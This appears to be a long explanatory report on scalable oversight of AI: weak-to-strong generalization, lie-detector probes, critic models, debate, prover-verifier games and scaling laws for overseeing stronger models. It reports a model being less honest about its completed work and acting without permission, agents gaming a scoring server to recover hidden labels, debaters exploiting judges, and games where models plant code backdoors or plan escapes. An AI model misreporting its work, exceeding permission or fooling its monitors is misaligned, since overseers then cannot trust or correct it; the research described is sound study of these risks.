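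A later case complicates the upward trend. In September 2026, OpenAI's internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. One model can't overturn a trend across many measures, but this case shows that a newer model can be less aligned than the one it was meant to replace. The tests also caught the problem before release, which supports AISI's judgement that current methods still work.

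### Whether the lag is a choice

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on persistence. The company planned to give the same base model more reinforcement learning, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

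OpenAI had already slowed down in August, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported at the time that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements slow model releases.

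A developer can choose to wait for its checks. The software company that He and colleagues studied could have held every change until someone had read it, and the changes that reviewers couldn't keep up with would have waited in a queue. Instead, it tracked the number of merged changes, which can rise whether or not anyone reviews them. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly.

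In Naito's model, cutting the growth in load from 30 to 15 percent a year also extends the 2.6 years to about 5, nearly as much as doubling the number of reviewers would. The institution would have to double the number of reviewers a second time to gain that much again by hiring.

However, delaying a release gives reviewers more time but no new skills, so it does little for a difficulty lag. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it already had tests for honesty and for staying within authority. During a delay, developers can't catch a fault that nobody has a test for unless they use the time to build one. A delay also doesn't address harm that occurs before release. The model that reached the public chatbot was still in training, so stopping it sooner would have required a faster response inside the company.

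A developer that waits for oversight to catch up may also lose ground to competitors that don't. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't tell whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. The company wants shared standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind. Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incident. Opponents of a wider slowdown argue that the risks are overstated and that restrictions on American research could let China move ahead. The lag is therefore partly a company's choice, but how much ground a company loses by closing it depends on what its competitors do.

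## Generalising from a small number of human checks

Developers who rely on unchecked outputs hope that a model fine-tuned on work people can check will also do well on work they can't. Their reasoning is that the model already has the relevant ability and only needs to be trained to use it. For example, a model that can write a complicated billing patch probably already has much of the information needed to judge whether the patch does what the programmer asked. If so, developers only need the checks to show the model that people want correct patches, not to teach it about billing.

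In one experiment, training only 13 parameters improved a model's mathematics, which suggests that such an improvement can take very little information. But in that experiment a program compared each answer with the right one, whereas people who label code patches also reward those that only look correct.

### A small model in place of the human supervisor

Nobody can score a model on questions that nobody can answer, so researchers at OpenAI used an analogy. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model play the part of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

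PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which identified 56.6 percent of test images correctly. A stronger vision model reached 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own best result, a PGR of 0.42. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate model. Another model reached only 60.7 percent with AlexNet's labels but had a PGR of 0.58, because it reached just 63.7 percent with correct ones.

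The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Gap recovered by simple fine-tuning | Best results with extra methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases with a small gap | Higher when a chain of intermediate models passed on the labels |
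| Predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 30–40%, but only with a stopping point chosen using correct labels |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to the problem developers face, and it had the weakest results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

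The large gain on the language tasks came from letting the student disagree with its supervisor. In this method, the student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

The researchers set α, the weight on the student's own verdict, to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives a statement a 20 percent chance of being true and the student judges it true, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, which is closer to the student's verdict. The method also sets the student's cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counts as true. That suited these tests, which the researchers had balanced, but it would suit patches poorly if 95 percent of them were correct.

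### What later studies found

The effect depends on pretraining, as it should if the hope is right. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment on hundreds of versions of open models saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining.

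Their mathematical analysis also explains why students stop improving. Once pretraining has brought the student close enough to the right answer, training on the supervisor's labels is certain to pull it closer only while its distance from that answer is greater than

φ / μ

φ limits how far the supervisor's bias can distort each step, and μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor changes neither number, so the student improves at first and then levels off.

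*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), another theoretical study, also traces the limits mainly to the supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already found that when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak required correct labels.

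Most of these tasks need a single verdict. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends the method to tasks in which a model takes a series of actions. Student models that learned from a weaker model's attempts consistently outperformed that model, recovering up to 39.4 percent of the ceiling model's performance.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic later returned to the difficult task of predicting preferences between chatbot answers. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

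The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, which a supervisor of superhuman work would not have. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Their best method also worked for judging mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. A method that had scored 0.78 in the small experiment improved Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they used the method poorly at that scale. The experiment shows that a weak supervisor's labels can be enough to recover nearly the whole gap on one dataset, but the agents needed scores based on the correct answers to find out how.

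### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers can avoid wrong labels by training only on problems people can label correctly, and hoping that the model then does well on harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured this with a similar score, the supervision gap recovered (SGR). All three results in it come from a test on hard problems:

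SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

If a model solves 40 percent of the hard problems without training, 52 percent after training on easy problems and 55 percent after training on hard problems, the supervision gap recovered (SGR) is 12 / 15, or 80 percent. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70 and 100 percent on questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. For example, high-school questions prepared models for college questions almost as well as college questions did. In some tests, only eight or ten examples in the prompt took the place of training, which is consistent with the model already having the ability. Easy data could work better than hard data when the hard labels cost more or contained more errors.

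Hase and colleagues also object to using the weak supervisor as the baseline, because a strong model with no training may already beat it. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 0.6. But if the strong model scores 70 percent without training, the supervisor's labels have added only 2 of a possible 10 points. In the chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors even did worse than the same model without training.

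Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question was, with a formula of the same shape as the one for reward models:

P(correct) = σ(model's ability − question's difficulty)

Researchers divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, then fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. On a broad test of professional and academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest level improved on other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle level upwards. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, training sometimes made models worse.

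Kordi and colleagues report the gain over an untrained model, while Hase and colleagues report the gain as a share of what hard labels would have produced. A small gain can be a large share if hard labels wouldn't have helped much either, but this can't explain the cases in which training made the model worse. Some of Kordi and colleagues' training sets were also very small, with about 76 questions per level in the smallest dataset and 132 in one of the mathematics datasets.

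The studies also define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, while Kordi and colleagues found that most such measures are only weakly related to how hard problems are for language models. The human measures are more relevant to oversight, because the concern is how models perform on problems that people can't check. Judged by human measures, the evidence is encouraging but mixed. Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy, and the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles but did no better than untrained models on the hardest ones.

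Even when training on easy problems works, it may have taught the model to respond to something other than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained one probe only on statements about which of two numbers was larger, and compared it with methods that use no correct labels but look for patterns such as consistent answers to a statement and its opposite.

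No method was reliable. Most lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, even though the researchers had chosen that solution at random. When used to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy. Most also gave confident answers about political opinions that have no correct answer.

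The probe trained on number comparisons had one notable success. It ranked a safe series of computer commands above a malicious one 87 percent of the time with the larger of two Llama models, but only 67 percent of the time with the smaller. No other method exceeded 75 percent when at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe. These tests covered probes and prompts but not fine-tuning, which might do better or worse.

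### Experts who can only rule answers out

Developers can collect partial information about hard problems instead of relying on transfer from easy ones. In the work of Yin and colleagues, for example, specialists rule out single options, and these "no" verdicts alone are enough to estimate a model's accuracy.

Suppose each question has four options and the model answers 70 percent of questions correctly. When it is right, a correct "no" never rules out its answer. When it is wrong, the "no" rules out one of the three wrong options at random, so it contradicts the model one time in three. Out of 1,000 "no" verdicts, the model is wrong in about 300 cases and the specialists contradict it in about 100. Multiplying by three gives the 300 errors. With K options,

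estimated accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of "no" verdicts that contradict the model

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. By the earlier formula, about 3.9 "no" verdicts are equivalent to one full label at this accuracy. But a randomly chosen specialist says "yes" one time in four, and a "yes" is a full label. Asking one specialist about each of 1,000 questions therefore yields about 250 full labels and 750 "no" verdicts, which together are equivalent to about 444 full labels.

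The multiplication also magnifies mistakes. If a specialist wrongly rules out a correct answer that the model chose, the estimate counts three errors where there were none. The specialist also has to be chosen at random. A hospital would naturally send a case to the most relevant department, but that would rule out some wrong options more often than others and bias the estimate. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining models into agents, and the resulting agents performed better.

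### Flagging lies that labellers miss

A detector can also decide which answers an expert needs to see. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on conversations in which a model has a reason to hide something. In one, an activist asks an assistant how preparations for a protest are going, and the assistant knows that a company has obtained the activist's personal data.

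The researchers trained a probe on answers they knew to be truthful or deceptive, then used it to help label pairs containing one answer of each kind. A simulated expert judged any answer the probe flagged, and a simulated cheap labeller judged the rest. A flagged lie was preferred to the truthful answer only about 12 percent of the time, but a lie the probe missed was preferred about 73 percent of the time, because the cheap labeller found it more appealing. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train the language model.

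Hollinsworth and colleagues varied three main things:

- the size of the model, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters in the Llama family and from 0.6 billion to 32 billion in the Qwen family
- the share of lies the probe caught during labelling, from 60 to 99 percent
- the source of the answers used to train the probe and the model

When the probe caught 99 percent of lies, undetected lies made up 34 percent of the trained model's answers for the smallest Llama model and 14 percent for the largest. The Qwen results were similar but noisier. A version that automatically rejected every flagged answer worked about as well, so the expert was no longer needed once the probe had been trained.

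False alarms did not improve in the same way. A probe trained on the same kind of conversation wrongly flagged less than 3 percent of truthful answers while catching 90 percent of lies, in all but the smallest models. When the probe was trained on a different dataset, the false alarm rate for Qwen models exceeded 30 percent. At the highest detection rates, a probe trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model. To keep false alarms low, a developer would therefore need known lies from the same kind of work, which are hard to collect where people can't tell what is true.

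If the probe catches 60 percent of lies, the truthful answer still wins about 64 percent of all comparisons. But a reward model that can tell the missed lies from the caught ones can learn to prefer the missed ones. This preference was stronger in larger reward models when the probe caught 80 percent of lies or fewer. Larger models still tended to lie undetected less often, because they lied less before reinforcement learning began, but this trend was weak at the lower detection rates.

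Real data would rarely pair a truth with a lie so neatly, and the experiments did not include models that reason at length before answering. Even in the best average result, about one answer in seven is an undetected lie.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 patches for the online shop and get 100 wrong. If the errors are random, every kind of patch still has mostly correct labels, and the student can learn what a correct patch looks like. If the 100 errors instead come from approving every faulty patch that involves a gift card, they follow a simple rule that a capable student can learn.

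Burns and colleagues tested both situations. They first gave the student its supervisor's internal features plus some extra ones, so that it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

They then made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, followed by "What do you think?" The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. With the method that lets the student disagree, the average fell from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent, although the share was much higher on a few tasks.

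This test is extreme, and the ordinary experiments give some reason for optimism. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though their training rewarded copying. Burns and colleagues doubt that this will continue when the supervisors are people, because pretraining data contains a great deal of human writing but little that would teach a model to imitate a particular small model's errors. A model that can predict how a reviewer will react is in much the same position as one that has the reviewer's verdict in its prompt. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that earlier studies generally assume clean data, but in practice both the supervisor and the examples it labels are often systematically biased.

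The correct answer may still be recoverable from the model's internal state. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned student models on the flawed labels and then trained a probe on correct ones. The probe reached 78 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for a probe on the original model and 82 percent for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made correct answers easier to recover, and the probe was also clearly more accurate than the students' own answers. Training a probe could be a good use of a limited number of expert checks. Ye and Benton similarly needed far fewer expert reviews once they retrained the grader on written comments.

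The expert checks would have to include the cases that the ordinary reviewers get wrong, and developers may not know which those are. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers to test them against. If the reviewers who overlook gift cards also label the test set, a student that approves faulty gift-card patches will get an excellent score.

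## Using AI systems to check AI systems

People can often confirm a fault that they wouldn't have found themselves, and most proposals for scalable oversight are designed to exploit this. For example, a reviewer who never thinks to test gift cards will approve the same faulty patch every time, but may see the problem at once after a hint to try one, which a language model could supply.

### Critics that point to possible errors

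A critic is a model that reads a request and an answer and comments on what may be wrong with the answer. A person then checks the comments. If the critic comments that the invoice patch rounds the total before subtracting the discount, the reviewer can go straight to that line instead of reading the whole function.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at OpenAI in which people looked for flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by a model. The assisted group found about 50 percent more flaws and took only slightly longer.

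Assisted labellers might have accepted bad criticism, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without, so even the assisted group missed more than half of the flaws. The people who had written these summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted group's criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent of the other group's, so the critiques didn't make labellers noticeably more likely to accept bad criticism.

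Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. A second result was less encouraging. When the task was to choose the better of two summaries, the model's own estimates of whether a summary was flawed worked better than the severity of the flaws it described in writing, and the difference didn't shrink in larger models. A model may therefore detect that an answer is bad without describing the fault in a way that a person can check.

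Two years later OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder named /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in /safedir2 would also have passed. CriticGPT quoted the line and recommended a safer comparison.

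To create most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and recorded their changes. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about the bugs, they could easily tell which critiques had found them. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python wrote their own critiques, taking about 50 minutes each. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs, but its critiques included more trivial or imaginary problems than human ones did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT's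 own.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique judged answers that severely only 6 percent of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, they suggest that a critic can direct people to labels worth checking again, even if most of the problems it reports aren't serious.

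These programs were short, and OpenAI's later code reviewer had to extend the approach to whole repositories. McAleese and colleagues also warn that a critic may remove some human biases from the labels but add new, consistent ones, which are the easiest for a student model to learn.

### Two models argue and a judge decides

Sometimes the reviewer can't tell whether the critic is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second model should then argue the other side. In a typical debate:

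1. Two copies of a model take opposing answers, such as "the patch is correct" and "the patch is faulty".
2. Each writes an argument without seeing what the other is writing in that round.
3. In later rounds, each responds to the other's earlier arguments.
4. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

If developers use the debate for training, they reward the winner. Suppose one debater claims that the program still applies the discount twice to an order with a gift card, and the other denies it. The judge can work through that one order without reading the rest of the program. Debate relies on the hope that defending a false answer is harder than exposing it.

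Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

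| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. In debates, persuasion helped the side with the correct answer more than it helped the other side.

The judges in this experiment lacked the story, so the debaters may have helped mainly by supplying passages from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Even on those tasks, a judge that could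 read the text and answered alone did better than one that relied on the debate. When everyone had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

Consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its answer. The judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. With an opponent present, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. This matters outside the laboratory because a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

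*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) provides some evidence that AI models debate better when they argue for positions they already favour. The experiment used subjective questions with no correct answer. If the same holds for factual questions, this tendency helps the judge only when the model's own view is right.

### When a debate helps the judge

Two studies from 2026 help explain why the results vary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) covers programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic agreed or disagreed, while the consultancy condition had no critic. The score in the table, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

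| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Effect of adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, within the noise |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, within the noise |

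In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while their rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same. Reducing wrong approvals is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked the solution far less often once they had the critic's text, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic.

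In these experiments, rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, so debate worked about as well as a CriticGPT-style comment that a judge verifies.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which debate helped people more consistently than models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50 percent. The gain from debate is substantial, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so their accuracy after debate was only about 8 points above chance.

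The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions the models hadn't debated, but the evidence for this is very weak. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, with p = 1.0, so the difference could easily be chance.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers didn't give them a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models already knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, which left less for a debate to add.

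These experiments used debate only to reach verdicts, whereas the original proposal was to train models on those verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did so. In one, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flawed rewards less than models given ordinary training on an AI system's feedback.

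### A wrong argument with no visible wrong step

Debate works when the honest side can show the judge a false step. In an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is wrong but neither debater can find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as an example.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes, but the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. 999 of these claims are true. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so the honest debater knows that one claim is false. Finding out which one requires information about the factors, which is far harder to get. If the honest debater challenges a claim at random, the judge will see the challenge fail 999 times out of 1,000.

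In this example the judge could run the same quick test and ignore the argument. The concern is long arguments in fields with no such test, where an expert might be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake.

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the false claim. The prover breaks its case into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. In the example, the estimator can assign 99.9 percent to each of the 1,000 claims, which is consistent with one of them being false. The prover can dispute any estimate, but it gains almost nothing by disputing the estimate for a true claim, because that estimate is only 0.1 percentage points too low. Disputing the estimate for the false claim would expose the prover's own error.

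The guarantee assumes that the prover and estimator have comparable computing power, so that the prover can't easily spot errors in the estimates. It also requires the honest side to have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. A correct proof with 1,000 essential steps might not qualify, since an estimator could give each step a 99.9 percent probability of being correct and make the proof look exactly like the false case. The judge must also evaluate the smallest claims correctly. As Kenton and colleagues note, the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged, and real training may stop well before that.

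### Answers that a weaker model can follow

Developers can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check, and this may be necessary. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

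The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover practised two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned a reward for convincing incorrect ones.

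For the discounted order, a helpful solution might read, "10 percent of €100 is €10, so the total is €90." A sneaky one might apply the discount twice, once to the item and once to the order, giving €81. Training on both teaches the verifier to reject the sneaky solution, and the helpful prover learns to write solutions that are easy to tell apart from sneaky ones.

After several rounds, people found the helpful prover's solutions as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of the solutions were correct. Accuracy was still lower than when training rewarded only the final answer, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. This suggests that tricks that fool a small model can fool people too, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

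The verifiers became harder to fool. After the first round, no new attacker trained against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size (measured by pretraining compute) succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable for several rounds. Verifiers a ten-thousandth of the prover's size gave poor results, and so did verifiers as large as the prover. An equal-sized verifier may fail because the prover can predict its mistakes too easily.

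The method needs the correct answer to every training problem, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. It could therefore help people check work in subjects where developers have plenty of answers, but nobody has shown that a prover trained on those subjects also writes clearly in subjects where answers are scarce.

### Overseeing a much stronger model

All these methods allow the checker to be weaker than the model it checks, so developers need to know how much weaker it can be. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They rated each model's skill in each role with the Elo system, which comes from chess:

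P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give a 50 percent chance of winning, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9 percent. The researchers then fitted lines relating skill in each game to general capability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. On that scale, a 400-point gap means people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

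They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model helps align a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages has an 80 percent chance of success, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. The table gives the estimated success rate at a 400-point gap with the best number of stages.

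| Game | Overseer's success | What the game leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Debate: judge which of two models is right | 51.7% | Debaters that cooperate to deceive the judge |
| Mafia: five villagers look for one hidden enemy | 13.5% | Groups of enemies, and players of differing ability |
| Backdoor Code: find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Attacks spread over many files |
| Wargames: stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Real escapes, since the models only describe their plans and another model decides what happens |

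Debate has by far the highest success rate in the table, but the result is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would win 50 percent of the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

The trends are more useful than the percentages. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters didn't win more often. This is encouraging, though neither side improved much on another set of questions. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers produced working backdoors more often, though they didn't hide them any better.

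These figures don't estimate the chance of controlling a real system. The researchers told the models to behave badly instead of training them to, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to people, and the models are now well behind the frontier. The success rates also come from extending fitted lines, so they depend on those trends continuing. The study does show that the success rate varies greatly with the task and with how much each side gains from being more capable.

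### When the checkers make the same mistake

Adding checkers helps only if they catch different errors. Suppose two checkers each catch 90 percent of faulty patches, so each misses a share *m* of 10 percent. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Faulty patches that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
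| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

If two AI checkers each miss 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 percent. A third such checker would reduce that to 0.1 percent. If the checkers all miss the same errors, the share stays at 10 percent however many are added.

Two different checkers also raise more false alarms than two identical ones. If each checker wrongly flags 10 percent of good patches, engineers who investigate every patch flagged by either checker will review 19 percent of the good patches when the checkers' errors are independent, but only 10 percent when the checkers are identical.

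The most serious objection to using AI systems to check each other is that they can make the same errors, because models often share training data, methods and even developers. A panel of models can therefore agree unanimously on a wrong answer. If the panel as a whole is no more accurate than the model it judges, the factor-of-two limit on saving expert labels also applies to it.

Developers can't estimate ρ, the correlation between two checkers' misses, from how often the checkers agree, since they may agree mostly on easy cases. They need to count how many known errors both checkers miss. If each checker misses 10% of 300 faulty patches, independent checkers would miss about 3 together, while checkers that miss the same patches would miss about 30. But if developers find the known errors with the same sort of checker, the set will leave out the errors that all such checkers miss. Planting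 bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the person who inserts a bug knows it is there. However, planted bugs may differ from natural ones, so the correlation may differ too.

Shared mistakes are most likely when a model checks its own work. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes 350 pairs of answers from GPT-4o, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same difficult question. GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance at identifying the right one. The model is old, and the researchers chose questions that it answered inconsistently, so they were especially hard for it. Still, a developer would most want a second opinion on such questions.

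A different model may do better even if it is no larger. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how improbable a second model found the answer. The second model only reads the answer, so the check is cheap. Its surprise is

surprise = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

The surprise would be 2 if the second model gave every token a probability of one half, and 100 if the probability were one in a hundred. In the paper's example, a model confidently gives the wrong year, 1942, for the United States' entry into the Second World War, and the second model gives "1942" a low probability.

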